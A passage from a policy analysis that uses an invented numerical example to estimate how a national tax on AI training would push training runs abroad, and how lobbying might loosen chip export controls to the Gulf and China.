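The invented example fixes the room for relocated training abroad at 20 units, but host countries are building more sites. This limit loosens if their sites grow faster than training in the taxing country. Suppose training at home grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with world chip sales, and the foreign room for relocated training grows 3.5-fold. For every 100 units of training at home, the room abroad then rises from 20 units to 28 after one year and 39 after two. By then developers can move all 30 units they want to, and leakage returns to 75%.

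If the room abroad only doubles each year, it shrinks relative to training at home, to 16 units after one year and about 13 after two. Leakage then falls to 62% and 56%. Actual capacity abroad would probably grow in jumps, because a single large site can hold several frontier runs. With several allied sites due around 2028, a tax that began in 2027 might cause little relocation at first and much more a year later. Faivre and Cen include gradual phase-ins among the options for designing an AI tax. A slow phase-in would be easier for developers at home but would give host countries time to finish their sites.

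The tax could also create pressure to loosen the chip rules. Taxed developers would have a new reason to ask for more licences in the Gulf, and Gulf governments would support them. If Washington agreed and the Gulf's room rose from 8 units to 18, developers could again move all 30 units, and leakage would return to 75%. A Treasury that was losing revenue would have a reason to oppose the extra licences.

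Looser rules for China would do more harm, because they would increase rival expansion. In the second case, with 20 units moved, 8 units of rival expansion would raise leakage to 28/30, or 93%. Ten units would raise it to 100%, and with more than 10 the world would do more training than before the tax. These figures count looser rules as an effect of the tax, which is right only if Washington would have kept the tighter rules without the tax.

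Nobody has direct evidence on whether lobbying in response to a tax would tighten or loosen export controls. Taxed developers would probably want strict rules for their Chinese competitors while asking for easier ones in the Gulf. Nvidia has long wanted to sell more in China, but a tax would give it little extra reason to lobby while chips are scarce, because other customers would buy any that taxed developers gave up. Once the shortage ends, a fall in American orders would reduce Nvidia's sales, and it would have more to gain from the Chinese market.

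The greatest risk is probably a political bargain in which Congress passes a training tax and the administration loosens the chip rules to compensate the industry. The H20 agreement of 2025 showed that the government was willing to trade export licences for money. If the AI Overwatch Act became law, such a bargain could not at first include Blackwell sales to China.
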